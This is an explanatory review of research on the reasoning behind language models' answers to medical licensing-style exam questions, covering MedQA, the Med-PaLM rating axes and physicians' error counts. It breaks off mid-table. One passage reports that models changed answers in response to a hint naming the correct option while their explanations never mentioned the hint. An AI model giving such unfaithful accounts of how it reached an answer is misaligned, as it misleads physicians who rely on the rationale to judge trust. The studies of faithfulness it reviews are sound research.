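# Quality of the reasoning behind language models' correct answers to medical exam questions

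## What a correct answer does and does not show

Many countries require doctors to pass a licensing exam, much of it multiple-choice, before they practise. Researchers test large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same kind of question, partly because a program can mark the answers by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. The models now choose the right letter nearly every time. They also write out reasons for their choices, which can't be checked against the key. Those reasons may be medically wrong, or they may be medically sound but have played no part in the choice. These are different faults, and finding them takes different methods.

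A licensing-style question is a multiple-choice question from a medical licensing exam or in the style of one. It usually presents a short patient case with four or five options. Most of the studies use MedQA, a public dataset that Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They collected its questions from real and mock exams publicly available online. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), including 1,273 in the test set. To comply with fair-use law, Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, though some later studies use a version with five. Of 100 questions they sampled, 98 were patient cases. These tend to need more than one step, because the reader has to work out the disease before choosing the test or treatment.

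Guessing earns 25% on the four-option version of MedQA, and the best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. The dataset is still in use, and its American questions are included in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. Jin and colleagues supplied the questions, the options, the answer key and 18 English textbooks in which to look for evidence, but no expert explanations of why the correct answers are correct. Anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning therefore has to bring in physicians or write a standard to compare it with.

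### One case, three explanations

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) includes a short MedQA case. A six-month-old boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and his neutrophils (white blood cells that swallow bacteria) contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The options are Chediak-Higashi syndrome (A), leukocyte adhesion deficiency-1 (B), congenital thymic aplasia (C), common variable immunodeficiency (D) and acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (E).

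The answer is A. Naamane, Harrach and colleagues (2025) describe Chediak-Higashi syndrome as a rare autosomal recessive disorder in *Contribution of Cytology to the Diagnosis of Chediak-Higashi Syndrome*. This means a child must inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The fault disrupts the movement of lysosomes, the compartments in which cells break things down. Giant granules build up in white blood cells, which then kill bacteria poorly, and in pigment cells, which makes the skin pale and the hair silvery.

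A rationale is any text that a model gives as the reason for its answer. A chain of thought is a rationale that runs step by step and comes before the final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which found that large models solved many more maths word problems when the prompt included a few examples worked out in such steps.

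The three rationales below all reach answer A for the case. They are illustrations, not model output, though the first follows the steps of a model's answer that Afolabi and colleagues published.

1. Repeated bacterial infections in an infant point to an immune defect. Light skin and silver hair point to partial albinism, which none of the other four conditions causes. The large vacuoles in the neutrophils fit a fault in the lysosomes. Chediak-Higashi syndrome explains all of this.
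2. Repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal neutrophils suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The disease is X-linked, which fits a male infant.
3. The infant has repeated infections, silver hair, flickering eye movements and an aversion to light. Eye signs of this kind together with albinism suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome.

Only the first rationale would satisfy a physician. The second includes the false claim that the disease is X-linked, which could do harm outside an exam. X-linked diseases mostly affect boys, so a doctor who relied on this rationale might see no need to examine the patient's sisters. Three of the five patients whom Naamane and colleagues describe were girls, one of them the younger sister of another.

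The third rationale describes the disease correctly. Naamane and colleagues list both eye signs among the typical features. But the question does not mention the boy's eyes, so the finding is invented, and a reader who knows the disease and does not recheck the case will probably miss the error. The second and third rationales are both examples of a correct answer with flawed reasoning, in which the right option is accompanied by a rationale that contains a false fact, a misreading or an invalid step.

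Multiple-choice questions can easily be answered correctly without sound reasoning. Chediak-Higashi syndrome is the only one of the five options that affects pigment, so someone who knew only that it causes silver hair could choose it without using any immunology. On a question about treatment, a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right drug if the same drug treats both diseases.

### Sound, faithful and plausible

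A rationale is sound if a physician would accept its facts and inferences as medically correct and sufficient to justify the answer, regardless of how the model arrived at that answer.

That second matter is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, follow earlier authors in distinguishing it from plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They criticize many researchers for conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and assumes it reflects how the model made the prediction. A physician who reads a rationale to decide whether to trust the answer is in much the same position.

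Plausibility is not soundness either. The rationale with the invented eye signs would convince most readers, including some specialists, and it is unsound.

A rationale can be sound but unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues also gave models the case with a hint, a line added to the prompt stating that the correct answer was A. Suppose a model would have chosen B without the hint, chooses A because of it, and then writes the first rationale above. A physician would accept every sentence, but the rationale would be false as an account of why the model chose A, because it omits the hint. Something like this seems to happen. Across 100 MedQA questions, hints to the right option changed between 9 and 14 answers, depending on the model, and the researchers' text search found no explanation that acknowledged the hint.

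The reverse is also possible. Suppose that training left a model with a false association between Chediak-Higashi syndrome and X-linked inheritance, and that the patient's sex did tip the choice towards A. The second rationale would then be a fair account of how the model reached its answer, even though the medicine is wrong. A physician can mark the error but cannot tell whether it influenced the choice.

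Jacovi and Goldberg argue that studies of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of the explanation, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue against using the answer key, since the explanation for a wrong answer can be faithful too.

Soundness and faithfulness call for different evidence. To assess soundness, researchers ask physicians to rate rationales, often on several evaluation axes, which are separately rated questions such as whether a response shows incorrect recall of knowledge. Or they score rationales against reference reasoning, an expert-written list of the steps that a good rationale should contain, sometimes with a second language model as the judge. To assess faithfulness, they change the input and check whether the answer changes. They either add hints or do an ablation, which means removing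 part of the question or the rationale.

Faithfulness and soundness are both matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to remain a "unicorn", because any explanation in words simplifies what the model computed. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs. Some reasoning is also hard to classify as sound or unsound, which affects the counts below.

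### Two ways of counting

An exam score divides answers into right and wrong. Judging the rationale as well divides each of those groups in two. The cells in the table below use the case of the infant with silver hair.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | *a*: option A, with the first rationale | *b*: option A, with the false inheritance or the invented eye signs |
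| **Wrong answer** | *c*: the first rationale, then the letter B by a slip | *d*: option B, on the strength of the infections alone |

The score is the share of answers in the top row, regardless of how they divide between *a* and *b*. Cell *c* should be small, since reasoning that is sufficient for the right answer rarely ends at a wrong one, but an answer can fall there if the model gives the wrong final letter or the answer key is wrong. The table does not record faithfulness, and a rationale in any cell may be faithful or unfaithful.

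Studies report the size of cell *b* either as the share of correct answers that have flawed reasoning, *b* / (*a* + *b*), or as the share of all answers that are correct but have flawed reasoning, *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). The second share equals the first multiplied by the model's accuracy, so it is smaller whenever the model gets any answers wrong. For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 12 of those 60 answers have flawed reasoning, the first share is 20% and the second is 12%. If two models had these same results but one study reported the first share and another reported the second, readers could mistake the gap between 20% and 12% for a difference between the models.

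A language model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. In an early count, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought with which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached correct answers to maths word problems. In the main text, they report that two of the 50 (4%) reached the correct answer by coincidence. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the problems, so correct answers with flawed reasoning made up roughly 0.6% of all its answers.

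Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The main text lists two coincidentally correct answers, but the appendix lists only one, plus five chains with minor imperfections that Wei and colleagues did not count as flawed. A stricter grader could have counted all six, or 12%. Medical graders must also decide whether a slip about inheritance makes an otherwise good rationale flawed.

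The low figure also may not apply to medical exams. Those maths problems were not multiple-choice, so muddled reasoning would seldom produce the right number. With four options, even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

Language models' scores on medical exams have risen. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national exam. The three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested scored 86% to 92% on a sample of MedQA questions. A model that scores 96% gets 40 questions in 1,000 wrong. If more than one in 24 of its correct answers has a flawed rationale, those answers outnumber the wrong ones, and the score does not distinguish them from correct answers with sound rationales.

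### Which text the graders read

"The model's reasoning" can refer to more than one kind of text. Wei and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought, which comes before the final answer, from explanations, which usually come after it. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so reasoning steps written before the answer are part of the input to it. An explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot have contributed to the answer. It may still be an accurate account of how the model reached the answer, but the procedure does not guarantee that.

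Wei and colleagues tested whether writing the steps before or after the answer affected scores. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, when it wrote no steps, 14.3% when it wrote them before the answer, and 6.1% when it wrote them after. Writing the steps first can therefore help a model find the answer, but this doesn't show that the steps decided its answer to any particular question. On an easy question, the model might have given the same letter without them. Wei and colleagues also caution that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths", whether the answer is right or wrong.

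Some current systems write a long chain of thought before replying, hide it from the user, and show a summary instead. A grader who reads only the summary may miss errors in the chain or find errors that the summary introduced.

Hidden chains also complicate the distinction between reasoning written before an answer and reasoning written after it. In their hint experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked for two to four sentences of reasoning, followed by the answer letter. If a model has already worked through the question in a hidden chain, it may have settled on the letter before writing those sentences. A researcher therefore can't rely on the order of the visible text to tell whether the stated reasons produced the answer. The order hardly matters to a physician checking the medicine, because a false statement about inheritance is false wherever it appears.

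## The Med-PaLM rating questions and how they were used afterwards

While developing Med-PaLM, a medical language model, Google researchers wrote twelve specific questions for physicians to answer when checking the medical content of a model's answers. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues set out the questions in a December 2022 preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, and *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in July 2023. Another group has since applied some of the questions to explanations of exam answers.

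The Med-PaLM paper reports both exam scores and clinicians' ratings of reasoning, but the two describe different outputs. The clinicians rated long answers to health questions from the public, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", and did not rate rationales for exam questions.

### The twelve questions

| | Axis | What the clinician judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific consensus | Whether the answer agrees with medical consensus, opposes it, or concerns a matter without one |
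| 2 | Extent of harm | How badly someone acting on the answer could come to harm |
| 3 | Likelihood of harm | How likely that harm is |
| 4 | Correct comprehension | Any sign that the writer understood the question |
| 5 | Correct recall | Any relevant or correct fact |
| 6 | Correct reasoning | Any correct reasoning step |
| 7 | Incorrect comprehension | Any sign that the writer misunderstood the question |
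| 8 | Incorrect recall | Any irrelevant or incorrect fact |
| 9 | Incorrect reasoning | Any incorrect reasoning step |
| 10 | Inappropriate or incorrect content | Anything the answer should not contain |
| 11 | Missing content | Anything the answer should contain but omits |
| 12 | Bias | Anything inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular demographic group |

Questions 4 to 9, the most relevant here, cover comprehension, recall and reasoning, with one question about success and one about failure for each skill. Liévin, Hother and Winther had used the same three skills to sort exam explanations earlier in 2022. None of the twelve questions is about whether the stated reasons led the model to its answer, so the ratings are evidence only about whether those reasons are sound.

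Singhal and colleagues began with an earlier scheme for judging health text written by models. After focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India, they added questions about consensus, harm, missing content and bias. Three clinicians then rated the same 25 answers from each dataset. After further interviews, the researchers changed the wording and response options. They also wrote instructions with sample ratings and revised them until the clinicians' approaches to rating converged.

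In the main study, a single clinician from a pool of nine rated each answer. The researchers call the framework a pilot and describe its axes as subjective and not exhaustive.

### Which answers the clinicians rated

The study used 140 questions. A hundred came from HealthSearchQA, a set of common web searches that the team had compiled, and 20 came from each of two older collections of questions from the public. Each question had one answer from a clinician, one from Flan-PaLM and one from Med-PaLM. The raters did not know the source of each answer.

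Flan-PaLM is a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Med-PaLM is the same model with a trained prefix added to its prompt. The researchers trained the prefix on answers by clinicians (40 according to the preprint, 65 according to *Nature*).

Flan-PaLM achieved the paper's main exam result, 67.6% on the four-option version of MedQA. The researchers had the model write 11 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. With a single chain of thought it scored 60.3%, the same as with none. Each correct answer in the 67.6% result therefore has 11 chains of thought behind it, some of which may have reached a different option. The preprint includes two of Flan-PaLM's explanations for MedQA questions as unrated samples.

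The tasks differ too. A good answer to "How serious is hepatitis A?", another of the search questions, is mostly a list of facts, so a model could do well on questions like that and still make poor inferences from an exam case.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of answers in which the clinicians found each feature.

| | Clinicians' answers | Med-PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension | 97.8 | 97.5 | 90.5 |
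| Correct recall | 97.8 | 95.4 | 76.3 |
| Correct reasoning | 97.7 | 93.5 | 85.7 |
| Incorrect comprehension | 2.3 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Incorrect recall | 3.6 | 16.9 | 23.1 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 2.3 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 1.4 | 18.7 | 16.1 |

Med-PaLM looks close to the clinicians on the three questions about correct features, but on the questions about errors, its answers showed incorrect recall and incorrect reasoning more than four times as often as theirs.

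These percentages come from small counts. Med-PaLM's 10.1% for incorrect reasoning is about 14 of 140 answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 16%. The clinicians' 2.3% is about three answers. Flan-PaLM's 14.3% is 20 answers, only six more than Med-PaLM's, so the study does not establish that the extra training reduced reasoning errors.

Med-PaLM's answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's (18.7% against 16.1%). The researchers suggest that the training led it to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. The raters considered a little over half of Med-PaLM's cases to be of great clinical significance. The 18.7% may include answers with no false statements, because the question covers anything that should not be in the answer. Question 8 is similarly broad, because a true but irrelevant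 fact counts as incorrect recall.

The *Nature* version has the same recall scores and the same 18.7% as the preprint. It shows the reasoning ratings in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the main text, so the reasoning figures above come from the preprint's appendix. Other differences are minor. For example, the share of Med-PaLM answers with missing content is 15.1% in the preprint and 15.3% in *Nature*.

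### Why "any evidence of correct reasoning" is a weak test

An answer gets a "yes" to question 6 if it contains at least one correct step, even if the rest is wrong. The table below rates the three rationales for the infant with silver hair on all six questions. The ratings are illustrative, and a clinician might dispute one or two of them.

| | Sound rationale | False claim that the disease is X-linked | Invented eye signs |
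|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incorrect comprehension | No | No | Yes |
| Incorrect recall | No | Yes | No |
| Incorrect reasoning | No | Yes | Arguable |

All three rationales pass all three tests of correctness. The second correctly infers the diagnosis from the findings but wrongly treats the infant's sex as further support. In a study that reported only "evidence of correct reasoning", it would get the same mark as the sound rationale.

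Singhal and colleagues were aware of this, and asked about correct and incorrect features separately because one long answer can contain both. Clinicians found correct recall in 95.4% of Med-PaLM's answers and incorrect recall in 16.9%. These add up to 112.3%, so at least 12.3% of the answers had both. By the same calculation, at least 3.6% had both correct and incorrect reasoning.

The questions about errors are therefore the better guide to whether the reasoning is sound, but a "yes" can mean either a trivial error or a dangerous one.

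### Med-PaLM 2 and the move to comparisons

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) used the twelve rating questions again in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, which evaluated Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2. The model answered the same 140 medical questions, and this time three physicians rated each of its answers. They found evidence of correct reasoning in 97.4% of ratings for the model and 97.1% for physicians' answers, and incorrect reasoning in 3.8% and 3.6% respectively. The researchers concluded that rating answers one at a time did not clearly separate the model from the physicians.

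They then compared answers directly on 1,066 questions from the same sources. A physician saw two answers to a question, without knowing who had written them, and chose the better one or declared a tie on each of nine axes. For reasoning, they merged questions 6 and 9 into one about which answer showed better reasoning steps. Raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer in 73.0% of cases and the physician's answer in 8.4%, and declared a tie in 18.6%. On recall, they preferred the model's answer in 80.1% of cases and the physician's in 8.8%.

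The 73.0% measures how often Med-PaLM 2's answer won the comparison on reasoning, not how often its reasoning was sound. An answer with a false step can still win if the other answer is worse or gives hardly any reasons. Length probably also affected the result. On the original 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, and the physicians' was about 338. The physicians were writing for a member of the public with average reading ability and had not been told to show their reasoning. A short answer with no errors could still lose to a longer one on "better reasoning steps". Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model.

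The one axis on which the physicians did better is consistent with this. Raters judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 26.6% of cases, and that the physician's answer did in 14.1%.

The models made more errors on harder questions. The researchers wrote 240 consumer questions to elicit harmful or biased answers, on subjects such as medical misinformation and unequal access to care. Physicians found incorrect reasoning in 20.2% of their ratings of Med-PaLM's answers and 3.9% of their ratings of Med-PaLM 2's. The detailed ratings for these questions cover only the two models' answers, not physicians' answers.

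As with the first model, none of these ratings apply to exam rationales. Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score, 86.5%, came from a separate version that the researchers had trained only for multiple-choice questions. The version that wrote the long answers scored 85.4%, using a method that combined many generated explanations for each question.

### The questions applied to exam explanations

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the Med-PaLM axes to explanations of multiple-choice answers in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*. They took 120 questions from an American Academy of Ophthalmology question bank, which is used for specialist training and revision rather than licensing. In spring 2024 they asked ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to answer each question and explain the answer in full. ChatGPT-4 answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 49.2%.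 Three ophthalmologists then independently rated both models' explanations for 50 of the questions.

Chen and colleagues reported six axes instead of twelve. They kept the axes for correct and incorrect reasoning and left out the separate scores for comprehension and recall. The percentages below are shares of the 150 ratings that each model received.

| | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
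| Correct reasoning | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 42.7 | 58.0 |
| Inappropriate content | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| Missing content | 42.7 | 30.0 |
| Possible bias | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Possible harm | 36.7 | 44.0 |

These ratings show the weakness of question 6. Gemini got half of the exam questions wrong, yet 88.7% of its ratings recorded "correct reasoning". Every rating of ChatGPT-4's five glaucoma explanations recorded correct reasoning, and 73.3% also recorded incorrect reasoning. Across all 50 of its explanations, at least 35% of ratings must have recorded both.

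Some errors accompanied correct answers. In one case, a model correctly chose capsular contraction syndrome, in which the membrane around an artificial lens tightens after cataract surgery. But it said this was another name for posterior capsule opacification, a clouding of the membrane behind the lens. The ophthalmologists warned that a doctor who believed this might use a laser treatment that could worsen the patient's vision. In another case, ChatGPT-4 chose the right option but said that eyelid lymphomas are not strongly associated with disease elsewhere in the body, which the ophthalmologists considered inappropriate.

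The published percentages combine explanations of right and wrong answers, but they allow a rough minimum estimate of how often raters found incorrect reasoning behind ChatGPT-4's right answers. If it got 17.5% of the 50 questions wrong, as it did of the 120, and every rating of those explanations recorded incorrect reasoning, wrong answers would account for 17.5 of the 42.7 percentage points. The other 25 or so would come from right answers, so about three in ten ratings of right answers would have found a reasoning error. This is far more than the Med-PaLM figures would suggest, although the models, questions and raters were all different. The sample is also small, and the models are now more than two years old.

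The 42.7% figure calls for some caution, because the example Chen and colleagues give of incorrect reasoning is questionable. In explaining how corneal thickness affects measurements of eye pressure, the model said that a thin cornea produces artificially low readings, and that doctors could therefore underestimate the true pressure. Chen and colleagues mark the second statement as an error and say that it should have been "overestimation". But a reading that is too low does underestimate the true pressure, so the model's conclusion follows. Either the write-up misreported the example or the ophthalmologists marked a valid step as invalid.

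### Scales, frameworks and rubrics

Other evaluations have replaced the yes-or-no questions with scales. A Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared models with clinicians on 11 domains, including logical consistency, omissions and harm. It used short patient cases from local primary care instead of exam questions. For agreement with medical guidelines, clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, on a scale that seems to run to 5.

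A rating scale distinguishes a slip from a serious error, which the Med-PaLM questions on reasoning cannot do. But an average score does not show how many responses were flawed. A mean of 4.5 out of 5 could come from responses that all have small defects, or from seven perfect responses for each response that scores 1.

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people had evaluated language models for healthcare, and used them to develop QUEST, a framework meant to make such evaluations more consistent. The name stands for quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style and persona, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. QUEST places accuracy under quality of information, separate from reasoning, and has no paired questions about correct and incorrect steps. It also covers matters that the twelve questions leave open, such as how to recruit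 evaluators and settle disagreements. QUEST offers guidance for running evaluations but no new ratings of exam rationales.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) replaces general questions with criteria that 262 physicians wrote separately for each of 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might describe a fact that a good response should include or advice that it should not give. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum available.

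This is much more demanding than looking for any evidence of correct reasoning, because one good remark cannot satisfy a criterion about something else. However, the criteria apply to responses in conversations, not to rationales for exam answers. The total score can also hide an error. If a response earns all 20 available points but loses 5 for a false claim, it scores 75%, the same as a response that says nothing false but omits advice worth 5 points.

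## Physicians' readings of explanations on text questions

Physicians who read language models' explanations for licensing-style text questions find faults behind right answers as well as wrong ones. It is harder to say how often, because only a few research groups have had experts judge the medical content of explanations behind right answers. Other groups read only the wrong answers or scored something other than the medical content. Most of the counts also come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they can't be used to describe the systems people use today.

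### Fifty chains of thought from InstructGPT

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on MedQA. They gave the model a question and a cue such as "Let's think step by step", let it write a chain of thought, and then asked for the letter of its answer. Christoffer Egeberg Hother, the medical expert among the authors, read 50 of these chains for correct and incorrect reasoning, recall of knowledge and reading comprehension. He marked each pattern that appeared at least once, so a chain with one good step and one bad step counts in two rows of the table.

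| At least one instance of | Right answers (16) | Wrong answers (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 (94%) | 20 (59%) |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 (87%) | 22 (65%) |
| Correct reading comprehension | 16 (100%) | 29 (85%) |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 (12%) | 29 (85%) |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 (25%) | 25 (74%) |
| Incorrect reading comprehension | 1 (6%) | 17 (50%) |

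The most common fault behind right answers was incorrect or insufficient knowledge. Only two of the 16 chains (12%) had an incorrect reasoning step, so that figure alone leaves out most of the faults. Between four (25%) and seven (44%) of the chains had at least one fault, depending on how many faults occurred in the same chain, which the counts do not show. With so few right answers, each chain changes the share by about six percentage points.

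Only 32% of the 50 chains of thought sampled from InstructGPT led to the right answer, compared with its score of about 46% on the full test set, with or without a chain of thought.

Hother also judged 47% of the wrong chains inconclusive, meaning the model had not narrowed the options down to one. It still had to give a letter, and Liévin and colleagues suspect that it defaulted to A or D. If the 16 inconclusive chains behind wrong answers ended in blind guesses among four options, one would expect about five other inconclusive chains to have ended on the right option by chance. The paper gives the inconclusive share only for wrong answers, so some of the 16 correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

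One of the published examples looks like such a case. A nine-year-old boy with leukaemia has a fever after chemotherapy, and the question is which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis. The answer is cytogenetics, meaning the abnormality in the chromosomes of his cancer cells. InstructGPT went through the four options in turn and wrote that children generally do better than adults, and that this chromosome abnormality goes with a poor prognosis. It then concluded that all of the factors indicated a poor prognosis, including the boy's age, which contradicted what it had just written about children. It chose the right letter without ever ranking the factors. With a different cue, the model chose age for the same question and wrote that children under ten relapse much more often.

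### What "concordance" and "logical reasoning" measured

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two teams tested it on official USMLE sample questions and scored its explanations. The percentages they reported are very high, but they don't rate the explanations' medical content.

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on about 350 text questions from the June 2022 sample exams. They entered each question without options, with options, and with options plus a request to justify the choice. Two physicians scored the responses, and a third settled disagreements. Concordance, meaning that the explanation agreed with the answer, was 94.6% across all responses. When the prompt asked for a justification, concordance was 99.1% for accurate responses and 85.1% for inaccurate ones.

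Concordance does not show that an explanation is sound, since 85.1% of ChatGPT's wrong answers came with an explanation that supported the wrong answer. The rationale that wrongly describes Chediak-Higashi syndrome as X-linked would also count as concordant, because it consistently supports option A.

Kung and colleagues also counted insights, which had to be new, not obvious and valid from the viewpoint of a student at the relevant stage of training. They found at least one in 88.9% of responses. This measure comes closer to assessing the medical content because an insight has to be valid, but a response needs only one, as with the Med-PaLM question about correct reasoning. The density of insights better distinguished accurate responses from inaccurate ones. On a question with five options, accurate responses averaged about 2.3 insights and inaccurate ones about 1.

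In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on 189 sample questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners. They credited a response with "logical reasoning" if it clearly identified the logic behind its answer. All 189 responses met this criterion, including the 74 that were wrong, so it can't separate good explanations from bad ones.

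The team then sorted the 74 wrong answers by type of error and labeled 51 as containing a logical error, either alone or together with an error of information. These 51 responses therefore had both "logical reasoning" and a logical error. The paper illustrates a logical error with a response whose logic is clearly stated but bad. It recognizes that a young woman has trouble taking pills regularly and still recommends oral contraceptives over an intrauterine device.

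Gilson and colleagues describe their measures as crude. Only the use of information from outside the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones, appearing in 105 of 115 right answers (91%) and 42 of 74 wrong ones (57%). The team counted this information without checking whether it was true, and looked for errors only in the wrong answers.

### GPT-4 rationales read without the question

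Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, looked for reasoning errors behind correct answers. They removed the options from MedQA diagnosis questions, so GPT-4 had to name the disease and could not just rule out the wrong options. In one prompt, they asked the model to list the possible diagnoses and then narrow them down. With this prompt, GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis for 78% of 498 questions.

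Two internal medicine specialists who co-wrote the paper read the first 100 of these rationales and counted inaccurate or illogical statements. They did not see the question, the reference answer or the grade. They found at least one such statement in 18% of the rationales for right answers and 65% of those for wrong answers. The average number per rationale was 0.11 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones.

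The two figures for right answers are hard to reconcile. If 18% of the rationales contain at least one false statement, the average number per rationale must be at least 0.18, not 0.11. Perhaps the 18% includes every rationale that either physician flagged, while the 0.11 averages the two physicians' counts. If the 0.11 is a plain count, at most 11% of the right answers can have had a false statement in their rationales.

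Because the question was hidden, the physicians could not work backwards from the answer key. They were also in the position that Savage and colleagues wanted to imitate, that of a doctor who assesses a model's account of a patient without examining the patient. But they could catch only errors visible in the rationale itself, so the rationale with the invented eye signs would probably have passed. The 18% figure probably leaves out both invented findings and real findings that the model ignored.

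The paper proposes that doctors use the rationale to judge whether to trust the answer. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 78 of the 100 answers were right, in line with GPT-4's score on the whole set. Then about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones came with a false statement, and 64 right answers and eight wrong ones did not. If a doctor noticed a false statement, the answer would be about as likely to be right as wrong. If the doctor found none, the chance of a right answer would rise from 78% to about 89%. That is useful, but about one in nine of the rationales without a false statement would still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

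Savage and colleagues published examples of good and faulty logic. In one good example, police bring in an agitated man they found undressing outdoors in extreme heat, and staff give him haloperidol, an antipsychotic. He then develops a high fever and rigid muscles. GPT-4 listed five possible causes, including heat stroke, and chose neuroleptic malignant syndrome because haloperidol can cause it and fever and rigidity are typical signs.

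In one of the faulty examples, a 15-year-old girl becomes confused after a camping trip, and a scan shows changes in both temporal lobes. GPT-4 reasoned correctly that she had a viral infection of the brain, but it chose *Naegleria fowleri* instead of the right answer, herpes simplex virus. It counted *Naegleria fowleri* "among viruses", although it is an amoeba. The reviewers added that the amoeba usually fills the spinal fluid with neutrophils, while the girl's white cells were mostly lymphocytes.

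All seven of the published rationales with faulty logic belong to wrong answers, and all four of the good ones belong to right answers. The physicians' count implies that some right answers also had flawed reasoning, but none of the published rationales is an example. One of the four good examples is debatable. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed frontotemporal dementia in a 65-year-old man by raising its probability from 10% to 30%, 50% and then 70% as it went through his symptoms. The symptoms fit the diagnosis, but the model gave no source for these numbers, and a strict reader could call them unsupported.

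GPT-4 scored between 72% and 78% whether the prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a list of possible diagnoses, quick association, physiology or probabilities. Savage and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model reached its diagnosis first and then wrote a rationale in the requested style. If so, the physicians' ratings would still apply to the rationales' medical content, but the rationales would not show how the model reached its diagnosis.

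### Ratings by the people who wrote the questions

In *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, Ch’en, Day and colleagues (2025) examined whether a medical school could give GPT-4's explanations to its students. The team ran the study in August 2023, so it too describes an old model. They took ten text-only patient cases from each of eight courses at one American medical school. GPT-4 chose an answer and explained every option. When it chose wrongly, the team told it the right answer and asked for new explanations.

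Each of the eight course directors, seven of whom had a medical degree, rated the explanations for ten questions they had written. They were well placed to judge accuracy because they knew what each question was meant to test. They also saw the questions, unlike the physicians in the previous study. However, most spent no more than four minutes on the explanations for each question.

GPT-4 answered 75 of the 80 questions correctly at the first attempt. The directors rated 62 sets of explanations (77.5%) as very accurate, 16 (20%) as somewhat accurate and two (2.5%) as somewhat inaccurate. The paper does not split these ratings by right and wrong answers, but at most five of the 18 sets rated below "very accurate" can belong to questions that GPT-4 first got wrong. Between 13 and 18 of the 75 correct answers (17% to 24%) therefore had explanations with these lower ratings. Ch’en and colleagues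 observed that the directors gave lower ratings to explanations for questions that GPT-4 first got wrong, so the true figure is probably near the lower end.

An explanation rated "somewhat accurate" may contain no false statements, so these figures are not a count of errors. The directors also said they would use 53 of the 80 sets without changes, 16 with minor changes and nine with major changes. They considered the other two unusable even after editing, and GPT-4 had answered one of those two questions correctly on its first attempt.

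### The types of error in wrong answers

Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) present the largest collection of GPT-4's exam explanations in *Beyond Accuracy*. In August 2023 they asked GPT-4 to answer MedQA questions, explain its choice and say why the other options were wrong. The 5,072 responses averaged about 258 words, and 4,153 were correct and 919 incorrect. Experts annotated 300 of the incorrect responses, chosen at random, and none of the correct ones.

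Roy and colleagues developed seven types of error with the help of two recent medical graduates. The first three are errors of reasoning, the next two of knowledge, and the last two of reading comprehension. The team applied these types only to wrong answers, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

| Type of error | Meaning | Possible behind a right answer? |
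|---|---|---|
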